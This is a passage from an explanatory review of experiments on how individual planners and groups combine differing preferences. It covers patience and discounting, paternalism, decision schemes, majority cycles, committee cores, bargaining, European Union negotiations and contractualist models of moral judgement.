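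People's role in the decision can have a similar effect. In the drinks experiment, choices moved towards maximising the sum when the researchers told participants they were players in the task. Someone who is equally likely to be either guest can expect half of the sum, so a self-interested person who doesn't mind risk should want it to be as large as possible. The same person acting as a planner might worry more about the less happy guest.

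The units matter because equal amounts need not be equally valuable. The third hour someone saves may matter less to them than the first, and 101 extra years of life is so unrealistic that participants may not have taken the number literally. The drinks experiment partly avoided these problems by stating in points how much each guest would enjoy each drink, but participants then had to imagine what a point was worth. An $\alpha$ estimated from dollars may therefore not apply to years of life or points.

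The studies also differed in their stakes. A planner may accept a small gain for one group when the worst outcome is a saving of only $1 on a medical visit, but refuse to let one person suffer for three minutes in cold water. Stakes, units and wording all varied together, so comparing the studies cannot show how much each contributed. An experimenter could find out by keeping the amounts the same and changing one feature at a time.

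### Combining different degrees of patience

People can disagree about when they want a benefit as well as how much they want it. A discount factor measures patience. If someone has a daily discount factor of 0.8, a benefit that arrives tomorrow is worth 80% as much to them as the same benefit today. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a household of two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. Both always receive the same benefits, and the household chooses the option with the larger sum of their two discounted values.

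| Benefit to each person | Value to the less patient person | Value to the more patient person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 today | 10 | 10 | **20** |
| 15 tomorrow | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 10 tomorrow | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 15 the day after tomorrow | 3.75 | 9.6 | **13.35** |

The household takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow, but it would wait the extra day if both benefits were a day further away, a pattern called present bias. Neither person shows it alone, since the less patient one never wants to wait and the more patient one always does. The household's choice changes because benefits lose value faster with delay for the less patient person, so the more patient person has more influence on the sum when the benefits are further away. Between today and tomorrow, the household acts as if its discount factor were 0.65, the average of the two people's factors. The factor rises to about 0.68 for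 the following day and approaches 0.8 for days in the far future.

The household could avoid present bias by using the average of 0.65 for every day, but it might then reject a plan that both people prefer. Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with two extreme people, one who cares only about today (a discount factor of 0) and one who cares equally about every day (a discount factor of 1). Suppose they can have benefits of 10, 10 and 10 over three days, or 11, 4 and 16. Both prefer the second plan, which gives the first person 11 instead of 10 and the second person 31 instead of 30. But a planner who uses the average discount factor of 0.5 values the first plan at 17.5 and the second at 17, and so chooses the first.

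Jackson and Yariv proved that if people have different discount factors, a planner with a smoothly varying utility function can be consistent over time and respect unanimous preferences only by using one person's discount factor and ignoring everyone else's. This is another case in which only a dictatorship satisfies several reasonable conditions.

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how planners choose. They used tokens of three colors, rather than real delays, to represent benefits in three periods. Real delays would have made the results hard to interpret, because students differ in how soon they need cash and some may be present-biased. The payments gave each recipient a fixed discount factor, so any inconsistency had to come from the planner.

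Three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. About a third chose as if they were maximizing total payments. The others also gave some weight to equality, though most gave it little. According to Jackson and Yariv, about two thirds of the planners passed up the larger total only when the standard deviation of payments was more than three times the difference in average payment between the options.

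These planners' results may be closer than they look to those of the people who chose among health proposals, although the planners seem to care far more about the sum. In the choice between 1, 101, 101 and 51, 51, 51, the standard deviation of the unequal proposal is 47, almost three times the difference in averages, which is about 17. Someone who usually follows the sum could therefore be close to choosing the equal proposal.

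The results are also a reason to be careful about inferring present bias in individuals and households. A researcher who fits one discount factor to the combined choices of many time-consistent people may conclude that people in general are present-biased. Similarly, someone who picks a lowbrow film for tonight and a serious one for next week could be combining motives that are each consistent over time but differ in patience.

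### Deciders with tastes of their own

A host who eats the meal has a preference too, and may give it more weight than the guests' preferences or refuse to serve something that seems unwise. In *Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk*, Ballyk (2025) studied this kind of decision with 221 students, who each chose for themselves and one other person. The options were a 50% chance of $10 and a sure amount, which rose from nothing to $10 in steps of 25 cents. For each amount, the decider could choose one of the two options or whichever the other person preferred.

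Suppose a decider choosing alone would gamble if the sure amount were below $4 and otherwise take the sure amount. When choosing for two, this decider might follow the other person's preference if the sure amount is between $3 and $5, but insist on the gamble below $3 and on the sure amount above $5. The wider this range, the more the decider is willing to accommodate the other person.

In the main version of the experiment, 43% of deciders followed the other person's preference for at least one amount, and 37% did so for at least two. Those who accommodated the other person typically did so over a range of about $2.50. Ballyk also tested whether deciders were using the other person's choice to randomize or to avoid responsibility, and found no significant support for either explanation.

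For 90% of the people who accommodated the other person, the range included the point at which they would switch when choosing alone. They also tended to accept attitudes to risk similar to their own. Among these people, 62% of the cautious deciders accepted only cautious or neutral attitudes, and 73% of those who liked risk accepted only risk-seeking or neutral ones.

A weighted sum can explain much of this without assuming that people favor those who resemble them. If the decider adds a fixed amount to the value of whichever option the other person prefers, the decision changes only when the decider is almost indifferent, near their own switching point. A modeler could therefore include the decider's taste as one more entry in the preference profile, with a larger weight. That weight would have to vary widely among deciders, since more than half of them never accommodated the other person.

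People who were uncertain of their own preferences may also be easier to influence. In another version of the experiment, people could choose each option with some probability, and Ballyk treated a tendency to mix the options as a sign of uncertainty. Among people who accommodated the other person, those who mixed options tended to accommodate over a wider range. The evidence is weak, because the relationship was clearly significant under only one of two definitions of accommodating.

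People can also impose their own standards when they have nothing to gain. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels let people decide which payments, available at different times, someone else could choose from. Many removed the options to take less money sooner, even when they could have given advice instead. They believed they were helping.

The results suggested that these deciders were trying to bring other people's choices into line with their own ideals, rather than protecting others from temptations they struggled with themselves. Researchers would mispredict such choices if they used only the recipients' preferences, or if they assumed that deciders want for others whatever they choose for themselves. To predict paternalism, researchers also need to ask deciders what they think people ought to choose.

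A personal stake can influence what people consider fair. In a 1995 study by Linda Babcock and colleagues, people read the same legal case before negotiating as the plaintiff or the defendant. The two sides disagreed about what settlement would be fair, but they disagreed less if they learned their role only after reading the case. A person deciding for others may therefore sincerely endorse a principle and still apply it in a self-serving way.

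But people also break their principles when they have nothing to gain. Andersson and colleagues showed each of 2,295 people in the UK one principle for comparing income distributions and asked whether they wanted to follow it. The participants then chose between pairs of distributions for ten strangers. The researchers told a randomly selected half of the participants when their choices conflicted with a principle they had endorsed. These participants could then change the choice, give up the principle, do both or change nothing.

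| Principle | Endorsed at first | Endorsed after seeing conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the lowest income | 50% | 10% |
| Raise the total income | 48% | 14% |
| Move money from richer to poorer if none is lost | 54% | 35% |
| Move money from richer to poorer even if some is lost | 41% | 13% |
| Reduce income gaps relative to the average | 28% | 5% |

The researchers designed the pairs to make conflicts likely, and people had up to three opportunities to give up a principle, so conflicts are probably less common in everyday decisions. Even so, for every principle except the transfer without losses, people gave up the principle more often than they changed their choice. Their own money was never at stake, so a gap between someone's principles and choices does not by itself show self-interest. A better test would give two groups the same choices and let the outcome affect the deciders' own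 payment in only one group.

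## How groups reach one decision

Friends who choose a restaurant together may never settle on a principle for combining their preferences. They argue, bargain, give way and vote, and the result may be one that none of them would have thought fair as a planner. Suppose three friends have these rankings:

- Dana: pizza, Thai, sushi
- Eli: Thai, sushi, pizza
- Farah: sushi, pizza, Thai

They vote between pizza and Thai, then between the winner and sushi. If everyone votes for the option they prefer, pizza beats Thai, sushi beats pizza, and Dana gets her last choice. If Dana expects this, she can vote for Thai in the first vote, and Thai then wins both votes. Someone who assumed that she voted for what she prefers would conclude that she prefers Thai to pizza. As with May's three marriage partners, the outcome also depends on the order of the votes.

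A modeler can try to represent each argument, bluff and vote, or skip these details and ask how members' initial opinions relate to the group's final decision.

### From initial opinions to a group decision

The psychologist James Davis took the second approach in *Group decision and social interaction* (1973), which introduced social decision schemes. A scheme gives the probability of each outcome for every way the members' initial favorites can be split. If each of $r$ members independently favors an option with probability $p$, and $d_k$ is the probability that the group chooses it when $k$ members favor it at the start, then

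$$P(\text{group chooses it}) = \sum_{k=0}^{r} \binom{r}{k} p^k (1-p)^{r-k}\, d_k.$$

Suppose five members each favor Thai over pizza with probability 0.6. Under majority rule, $d_k$ is 1 when at least three members favor Thai and 0 otherwise, so the probability of Thai is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683. If one supporter is enough, the group fails to choose Thai only when nobody favors it, so the probability of Thai is $1 - 0.4^5 = 0.990$. The table also gives the results when each member favors the option with probability only 0.2.

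| Scheme | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.683 | 0.058 |
| Proportional (influence matches a faction's share of the group) | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Equiprobability (each option with a supporter is equally likely) | 0.534 | 0.336 |
| Two supporters suffice | 0.913 | 0.263 |
| One supporter suffices | 0.990 | 0.672 |

Majority rule makes a group more likely than its individual members to choose a popular option and less likely to choose an unpopular one, and the effect grows with the size of the group. If each member independently has a 0.6 chance of favoring an option, the probability that a majority favors it is 0.683 in a group of 5 and 0.753 in a group of 11. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) gives the example of the 1992 American presidential election, in which Bill Clinton's 6-point lead among voters became a 37-point lead in the electoral college.

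If $p$ is 0.5, the majority, proportional and equiprobability schemes all give 0.5. So an experimenter who picks a question that divides people evenly and records only the groups' decisions can't tell these schemes apart. It is better to ask members privately what they favor before they talk, and then see what groups with each initial split decide.

Kerr and colleagues explain that a decision scheme summarizes everything that happens between the initial opinions and the decision, including persuasion, conformity and forgetting. A good fit to the majority scheme therefore does not show that a group voted. *A Comparison of Normative and Interactional Explanations* (1982) compared Davis's theory with a model based on what members said during discussion. The results largely supported the prediction that decision schemes would have their effect through the discussion. A modeler who only wants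 to predict decisions could still leave the discussion out.

### Tastes and demonstrable answers

According to Kerr and colleagues, majority schemes have the widest support and fit group decisions about attitudes, bets and jury verdicts, among other things. Tindale and Winget (2017), in *Learning While Deciding in Groups*, report that a two-thirds majority describes mock criminal juries well, and that in most other choices between separate options, groups tend to pick the option with the most initial support. Kerr and colleagues knew of no task for which the strictly proportional scheme had been accurate.

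Patrick Laughlin distinguished matters of judgment, such as politics and taste, from problems whose answer group members can demonstrate to each other. On an easily demonstrated mathematics problem, one member with the right answer is often enough for the group to adopt it. The members must share a way of judging answers, have enough information, and be able to recognize the solution when they see it. The person who found it must also be willing and able to explain it. When these conditions are only partly met, that person may need another member's support. The number of correct members a group needs matters a lot on hard problems. If each of five people has a 0.2 chance of solving one, a group that accepts any demonstrated solution succeeds 67% of the time, while a group that follows the majority succeeds 6%.

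The friends' choice of restaurant is a matter of taste, so majority rule is a reasonable first guess. It may fit less well if they don't much care where they eat. Norbert Kerr found in 1992 that large factions had less of an advantage when the issue was less important. If faction size didn't matter at all, the group would be equally likely to pick any option that somebody favors. This rule has fit only a few unusual tasks, but friends who mainly want to avoid an argument might roughly follow it.

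Majority schemes don't work well for choices along a scale, such as how much to spend, because each member may have a different favorite. Suppose the five friends want to spend $20, $22, $25, $30 and $60. The mean is $31.40 and the median is $25. Tindale and Winget report support for both as predictors of group decisions, including a good fit between the median and the damages awarded by mock civil juries. They also describe Davis's 1996 model, in which every member has some influence but those whose positions are closer to the others' have more. This fits Ambrus and colleagues' finding that groups neither weight all members equally nor follow only the middle one.

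Exaggerating a preference can raise the mean without changing the median. If the friend who prefers $60 asks for $100, the mean rises by $8 and the median stays at $25. In LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026), the philosopher Christian List also describes the median as harder to manipulate. Members who suspect each other of exaggerating have a reason to discount extreme requests, so groups could follow the median even if everyone considers the mean fairer.

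### Why majority rule is so common

One explanation is that majority rule is accurate for the effort it takes. If five people each have a 0.6 chance of being right about a question with two answers, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.683, by the same arithmetic as before. *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions* (Hastie and Kameda, 2005) compared nine rules in a simulation. In the task, as described in Cognition and Culture's *Long live the majority!*, agents with imperfect clues guessed which of ten patches held the most resources. Plurality did about as well as averaging everyone's estimates of all ten patches, although it needs only one vote from each member. Both regularly did better than following the member with the best record. Hastie and Kameda found much the same with psychology students.

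The members of these groups did not talk to each other and were about equally skilled. If one member had been an expert, following that person might have worked better. A more basic limitation is that one patch was in fact the best, whereas the friends' votes for Thai food are not estimates of a fact. Accuracy therefore cannot be the reason the friends should follow the majority. Accuracy could still explain why they do, if people get used to majority rule where it helps them find the right answer and then apply it to matters of taste. The simulation supports the first half of that explanation but does not test whether the habit carries over.

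### Committees with no majority winner

The friends' rankings form a cycle, so repeated majority votes can lead to almost any option. For example, there might be a second sushi place that all three rank directly below the first. If the friends start with the better sushi place, a majority prefers Thai. A majority then prefers pizza to Thai, and another prefers the worse sushi place to pizza. After three majority votes, the group has chosen a restaurant that everyone likes less than the one they started with.

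In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott tested how committees decide when their members prefer different outcomes. Committees of five had to agree on a point in a two-dimensional space, as if setting two policies at once, and the payoff from each point differed between members. Any member could propose a change, the committee voted between the proposal and the current point, and the process ended when a majority voted to stop.

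In some experimental committees, one point could beat every other in a majority vote. Theorists call this point the core, and in these experiments it is the same as the Condorcet winner. These committees chose points at or near it. Other committees had no such point, but their decisions were still far more orderly than some theories implied. Members also behaved considerably differently when the stakes were high than when they were low, so experiments in which participants have little to gain may mislead.

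In *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making*, Grofman and Godfrey (2014) count 14 distinct models in the original study, more than half of which were clearly inconsistent with the data. The core did best, but researchers had no good prediction for committees without a core until they could compute the uncovered set. An option belongs to this set if, for every other option, it either beats that option or beats something that does. The worse sushi place does not belong, because it beats only pizza, and pizza loses to the better sushi place. In a reanalysis of about a dozen of these committee experiments, 90% of the decisions fell within the uncovered set.

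That is a good result for a theory that assumes nothing about fairness. However, Grofman and Godfrey report that a rival theory also accounts for 90% of the decisions. It predicts that groups settle on points that few others can beat. Both theories predict decisions near the middle of the members' positions, where people trying to treat everyone decently might also end up. Neither describes the steps a group takes to get there.

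Later experiments suggest that even when a core exists, it does not always predict what a committee will choose. *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) again found the core relatively accurate, both under simple majority rule and under rules that restricted the procedure. But *Experiments on the Core* (1981) found that in open discussion, its accuracy could depend on features of the options that the theory treats as irrelevant. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller reported in 1984 that committees sometimes chose an alternative that was fairer to all the members instead of the core.

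In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Jan Sauermann had the same committees decide repeatedly, with fixed preferences and two of the original configurations. Their decisions moved away from the core over time, and whether a core existed made no noticeable difference. Perhaps members who meet again have more reason to share the benefits. A model fitted to single meetings could therefore be poor at predicting the decisions of a committee that meets every week.

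An institution's rules can also affect whether a core exists, even when the members' preferences stay the same. Bottom, Eavey and colleagues, in *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability*, studied the requirement that a majority of each of two chambers approve a proposal. This requirement makes a core more likely to exist, because a change that would pass in a single chamber can fail in one of the two.

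### Bargaining when anyone can refuse

In a five-member committee with majority rule, three members can ignore the other two. When two people bargain, either can refuse, so it is hard to impose a bad outcome on one of them. The decision rule also affects a group's apparent preferences. According to *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026), a group that needs every member's approval for a project acts roughly as if it had the preferences of the member who values the project least. If any one member can approve the project, the group acts roughly like the member who values it most.

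For example, suppose four of five friends would each accept a Thai restaurant with probability 0.9, but the fifth only with probability 0.2. Each of the five would accept pizza with probability 0.7. Thai has the higher average probability of acceptance, 0.76. But if the friends answer independently and all must agree, Thai passes with probability $0.9^4 \times 0.2 \approx 0.13$ and pizza with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. The group therefore looks as if it cares about its least satisfied member, even if each friend considers only their own preferences.

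Bargaining experiments show what people accept when equal payments would reduce the total. In *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) found that pairs avoided equal payments if another agreement would have been better for both people. Even when no other agreement was better for both, many pairs chose unequal payments with a larger total, and they did so more often when the better-paid person would earn even more. Pairs that failed to agree received nothing.

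| Contract | Total | Product | Smaller payment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 2,500 | 50 | 0 |
| 90 and 45 | 135 | 4,050 | 45 | 45 |
| 120 and 45 | 165 | 5,400 | 45 | 75 |

Raising the larger payoff in the unequal contract from 90 to 120 makes that contract better by the sum and by the Nash product. It makes no difference under maximin, and pairs that mainly disliked unequal payoffs should move towards the equal contract. The pairs' behavior therefore counts against maximin and a strong dislike of inequality, but it doesn't distinguish between the sum and the Nash product.

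The 2015 version of the study also reports that pairs were more likely to choose the equal contract when it lay between two unequal ones. Neither the sum nor the product explains this, since both still favor the unequal contracts when the options are 50/50, 90/45 and 45/90. De Clippel and Eliaz's bargaining rule does predict the change. With only two contracts, each person's favorite is the other's last choice, so the contracts tie. With three, the equal contract is the only one that neither person ranks last.

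Deadlock could also produce this result. Two people who both want the 90 may split evenly because neither will give in. We could test this by having planners choose among the same contracts for two strangers. Planners have nobody to bargain with, so the effect should be weaker among them if deadlock is the cause.

### Averages in the European Union

Governments can vote on European Union laws, but they also bargain over many issues and usually prefer to reach agreement. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen, Thomas König and their colleagues compared rival models of these negotiations. For each of 162 disputed issues, experts placed each government, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated how much each one cared about the issue.

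One of the more successful models was a weighted average. If $x_i$ is the position of participant $i$, $c_i$ is their power and $s_i$ is the salience of the issue to them, meaning how much they care about it, the predicted outcome is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i c_i s_i x_i}{\sum_i c_i s_i}.$$

In the invented case below, the prediction is 64,000 / 1,600 = 40. The unweighted average would be 53, and the median 60.

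| | Position | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 800 |
| Country 2 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Country 3 | 100 | 5 | 80 | 400 |

The formula doesn't require anyone to compute an average. Achen showed that it approximates the Nash bargaining solution when failure to agree would be very bad for everyone. Suppose participant $i$ gains $K - s_i(x-x_i)^2$ from an agreement at $x$, where $K$ is the large cost of having no agreement, and power enters as an exponent in the product. The logarithm of the product is

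$$\sum_i c_i \log\bigl(K - s_i(x-x_i)^2\bigr) \approx \text{constant} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i c_i s_i (x-x_i)^2,$$

and the weighted average is the value of $x$ that makes this as large as possible. Self-interested bargainers could therefore reach an outcome that looks like a deliberate compromise.

The weighted average predicted better than models that followed the formal legislative procedure step by step. Thomson's *Resolving Controversy in the European Union* (2011) extended the comparison to the years after the 2004 enlargement, with a similar result. But even the better models typically missed by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale. If outcomes were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 50 would miss by 25 points on average.

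An average cannot avoid some of these errors. If an issue has only two possible outcomes, at 0 and 100, a prediction of 60 must be wrong by at least 40 points, even if it is closer to the more likely outcome. The experts' estimates were also imprecise, and an expert who knew how a negotiation had ended may have remembered the winners as more powerful or more interested than they were. The studies are good evidence that bargaining among governments resembles compromise more than a contest that one majority wins outright, but they are weaker evidence for these particular weights.

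### Cycles on real ballots

If all rankings are equally likely, a majority cycle like the friends' occurs in 12 of the 216 profiles for three people and three options, or 5.6%, and in almost 9% of profiles for very large groups. Real opinions are not spread so evenly. In *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006), Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found almost no evidence of majority cycles in actual ballots and surveys. A year later, Regenwetter and other colleagues found that Condorcet, Borda and plurality agreed to a surprising degree in four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates.

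These results depend partly on how researchers fill in the preferences that voters leave off their ballots. Suppose 100 people vote on three candidates and 30 of them name only their favorite.

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, with no other candidate ranked |
| 6 | A > C > B |
| 36 | B > C > A |
| 28 | C > A > B |

A beats B by 64 to 36, and C beats A by 64 to 36. If the 30 voters are indifferent between B and C, then B beats C by 36 to 34 and there is a cycle. If they would have ranked C second, like the six others who put A first, C beats B by 64 to 36 and is the Condorcet winner. We can't determine from the ballots which assumption is right. Regenwetter and colleagues stressed that such results depend on the model, and analyzed the same data under several assumptions. A finding that cycles are rare is more convincing when it holds under all of them.

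When different voting rules produce the same result, the people running an election can worry less about which rule to use, but the election is poor evidence of which rule people would follow themselves.

### What discussion does to preferences

Discussion can also make cycles less likely by changing people's preferences. Suppose three friends have to choose between a mild, a medium and a hot curry.

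| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 | mild, medium, hot | mild, medium, hot |
| Friend 2 | medium, hot, mild | medium, hot, mild |
| Friend 3 | hot, mild, medium | hot, medium, mild |

Before the discussion, the rankings form a cycle. The third friend then starts comparing the dishes by spiciness, as the other two friends do, and the medium dish now beats each alternative by two votes to one. The friends still have three different favorites, but they now agree that the question is how spicy the dish should be.

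List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean looked for this effect in deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens answers questions before and after discussing an issue. In a 2013 paper, they measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single ordering of the options, as the "after" rankings in the example fit the order from mild to hot. That share rises from two thirds to 100% in the example. It also rose in the polls, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, but people did not generally come to agree more on what to do.

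A model that uses only the rankings people held before a discussion would leave out this change, so a modeler could attribute the outcome to the group's rule when the rule stayed the same and the rankings changed. Ambrus and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking people for their private choices again after the discussion, and anyone modeling the friends could do the same.

### Which procedures people prefer

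People's opinions about procedures are another kind of evidence. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) asked people how a committee should combine its members' opinions about conflicting arguments, for example about whether a witness could have recognized a suspect. They compared plurality, which adopts the opinion with the most votes, with a principle that adopts nothing any member rejects and so can leave the committee undecided. They varied the size of the minority (one or four people out of ten), whether the decision would harm someone, and whether members would have to defend it or share the blame. People generally preferred plurality, though not in every condition.

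Voters in the United Kingdom also supported plurality in a 2011 referendum, when 68% chose to keep it for parliamentary elections rather than adopt runoffs on a single ballot. Yet at most 1% of the Zurich planners used plurality. The referendum is weak evidence that British voters have a different idea of fairness, because the parties campaigned on it and had seats to gain or lose. In a 2015 study of French voters, André Blais, Jean-François Laslier and colleagues found that people's opinions of voting rules depended partly on how their own side would do. To find out what people think is fair, researchers would have to ask them to choose a procedure before they know which side they will be on.

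### Majority rule in groups and compromise among planners

Groups that choose between separate options mostly follow the majority, whereas most planners favor options that few people rank last. The simplest explanation is that researchers have given groups and planners different problems. In many studies of decision schemes, groups chose between two options, such as guilty and not guilty. With two options, every scoring rule that gives first place more points than last place follows the majority, and so did 99% of the planners once the third option was removed from the rankings.

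The usual schemes also leave out second choices. In one Zurich profile, two people rank A first, three rank C first and all five rank B second. Most planners chose B. A model based on initial favorites treats this group as a 2–0–3 split among A, B and C, so the majority, proportional and equiprobability schemes all give B no chance. Someone who fitted these schemes to groups that often chose B would find that the schemes failed, but could not predict which groups would choose B.

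Groups compromise when they choose along a scale. The median is consistent with both compromise and majority rule, because it lies in the middle and can beat every other option in a majority vote. So there may be little conflict to explain until researchers give groups and planners the same set of preferences over at least three separate options.

If groups still choose C more often than planners do, there are several possible reasons. For each one, the table lists a change to the experiment that should make groups choose B more often if that reason is correct.

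| Possible reason | Change to the experiment |
|---|---|
| Members know only each other's favorites | Show everyone the full rankings |
| Three members can outvote the other two | Require all five to agree |
| C's supporters want their own first choice | Have the five decide for another group with the same rankings |
| Members don't expect to need each other's goodwill | Have the same group make a series of decisions |

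The experimenter should make these changes one at a time, because requiring agreement may also lead members to talk more and learn each other's second choices. Members should also rank the options privately before and after the discussion. If some of C's supporters rank B first afterward, the group may have chosen B by ordinary majority rule.

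## What people may be computing

If a planner always picks the proposal with the largest Nash product, the formula predicts their choices, but they may not be calculating the product. A description of their mental steps would include what they look at, what they compare and when they stop.

People probably don't multiply. Few can compare 20 × 90 × 90 with 55 × 55 × 55 in their heads, and participants in the participatory budgeting experiment chose inconsistently when they were trying to maximize a product. The results from Moore and colleagues also suggest this, because people chose the proposal with the highest product more often with the area chart than with the volume chart, which displayed the products directly. They were probably using an easier method that usually leads to the same choice.

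A modeler who only wants to predict more choices of the same kind can ignore the steps people follow. The steps matter when the numbers get harder, time is short or the display changes, because an easier procedure that matched the formula before may then give different answers.

### Imagining a negotiation

People may ask themselves what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate. Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed this idea, called virtual bargaining, in 2014 to explain how people coordinate without talking. Suppose two players must each pick A or B separately. If both pick A, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 9. If both pick B, they get 1 and 11, and if they differ, they get nothing. Player 1 would never agree to B in a negotiation, so both can work out that they should pick A. A also has the larger total payoff in this game, but in other games players did not simply choose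 the largest total.

*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to judgements about when people may break a rule. In the story it used, a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to the property of Hank's neighbor, such as painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. The obvious rule is that only the owner may alter the property. But if the stranger offers $1 million, the neighbor might happily agree in return for a share of the money.

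The researchers compared several accounts of how people judge Hank's choice.

| Account | Does a larger offer make the deal more acceptable? | What Hank owes the neighbor if he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | No | No clear prediction |
| Largest total benefit | Yes | Half, if an extra dollar matters less to richer people |
| Hank's own concern for his neighbor | Yes | An amount that depends on the damage |
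| Imagined agreement | Yes | Either the cost of the damage or half the money |

To estimate what the neighbor would demand, the researchers asked 100 other people how much someone would have to be paid to accept each kind of damage. Their model used a figure high enough to satisfy about nine people in ten, and other cutoffs gave similar results. If that figure were $500 for the mailbox, Hank could accept an offer of $1,000 but not one of $100.

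In the main study, 360 people each judged ten kinds of damage at one offer amount, which varied between participants from $100 to $1 million. For some participants, the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son instead of offering money. People accepted the deal more often when the offer was larger and less often when the damage required more compensation. Many thought Hank should give his neighbor half the money. When the offer was large enough to cover the damage, payments other than half tended to rise with the compensation people would demand.

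About 60% of participants rejected every case they saw, as if following a strict rule. That figure probably overstates how many people would refuse any offer, because someone who rejected every case at $100 might have accepted $1 million. The offer and the damage still affected the judgements of the remaining 123 people, but the estimated effect of the offer was about half as large as in the full sample (0.073 against 0.136).

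People might have combined a concern for total benefit with a concern for the neighbor, so the researchers ran another study. In it, Hank picks a stranger, Steve, from the phone book and can earn $1 million by having Steve's house painted. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house someone repainted by accident. He would have as much reason to pay Carol as Steve if he only cared about strangers with repainted houses, and he could give the money to charity if he wanted to do the most good.

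| Most acceptable choice | Share of 163 participants |
|---|---|
| Accept and pay only Steve | 42.3% |
| Refuse | 41.7% |
| Accept and pay both Steve and Carol | about 10% |
| Accept and keep the money | 3.7% |
| Accept and give the money to charity | 1.8% |
| Accept and pay only Carol | 0% |

This counts against both alternatives. But someone who follows the rule "pay for what you damage" would also pay Steve and not Carol, without imagining any negotiation.

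The researchers then described the neighbor as either reasonable and likely to agree, or unreasonable and likely to refuse even if agreeing would make him better off. A first run with 145 people was inconclusive, but with a further 582 the result was clear. People more often favored accepting the offer and sharing the money when the neighbor was reasonable. Judgements therefore depend on whether the affected person would consent. But participants could tell from the description whether he would probably agree, so they didn't need to simulate the bargaining.

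### Cheap substitutes for a negotiation

Imagining a negotiation takes effort, and holding a real one takes more. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that people try to save effort. Contractualism is the view that an act is right if the people it affects would agree to it. "Resource-rational" means that a person weighs the benefit of a better answer against the effort needed to find it.

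People can save effort by imagining a discussion instead of holding one. They can also reuse a standard instead of working out new terms each time. The standard may be a rule about actions, such as leaving other people's property alone, or a set of weights on different people's welfare. A host might follow the rule "never serve what a guest hates" on ordinary evenings, and imagine the guests discussing the menu only when planning a wedding.

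On this theory, rules and welfare calculations both approximate what people would agree to, and that agreement need not maximize the total. Suppose two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The total is largest, at $20, if the second person gets all the tokens, but the first has no reason to agree to that. Maximizing the Nash product gives each person five tokens, for a total of $15.

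The theory also has to explain when people switch from a rule to an imagined negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives language models explicit instructions to simulate bargaining if the situation is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate. It is harder to know how people decide. As Levine and colleagues point out, a person who worked out both answers to check whether the rule was wrong would lose the time the rule was supposed to save. They suggest that unusual cases may prompt people to bargain in their heads. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that the process people use depends on more than their capacity to compute, since quick judgements persist and some people prefer certain kinds of judgement.

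Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, object that people are bad at simulating agreement. Negotiators overestimate how fair their own position is and how far others will accept it, and they often misunderstand the other side even after negotiating. Imagined bargaining could still describe what people do, since they may do it badly, but a modeler should expect people who have a stake to imagine agreements that favor themselves. Mullen and Bauman also note that people use several standards of fairness, such as equality, need and reward for contribution, and that the theory doesn't adequately explain how these compete.

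### Simpler strategies with the same answers

A planner may use a much simpler method than imagining a negotiation. They could avoid the option containing the smallest gain, pick the option that looks most equal, or count how many people prefer each option.

| | Savings for groups 1, 2 and 3 | Product | Smallest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20, $90, $90 | 162,000 | $20 |
| B | $30, $40, $45 | 54,000 | $30 |
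| C | $55 for each group | 166,375 | $55 |

C has the largest product, the best worst outcome, and the most equal split. If we reduce C's saving from $55 to $25 for each group, its product falls to 15,625 and the strategies no longer all lead to the same choice.

| Strategy | Choice when C saves $55 | Choice when C saves $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Nash product | C | A |
| Avoid the worst outcome | C | B |
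| Prefer the equal-looking option | C | C |
| Count supporters | A | A |

Someone who counts supporters picks A in both cases because groups 2 and 3 always do best under A. Maximizing the utilitarian sum also gives A both times, so we would need another case to tell the two rules apart.

Counting supporters is a sensible strategy when people mainly need to agree. In *Local majority-with-inertia rule can explain global consensus dynamics*, Gaisbauer, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese (2022) studied 342 networks of seven people in a coordination game. Participants with no stake in the outcome tended to follow the majority of the people they were connected to, but also to keep their current choice. The Zurich planners did not need to coordinate, and almost none of them followed plurality.

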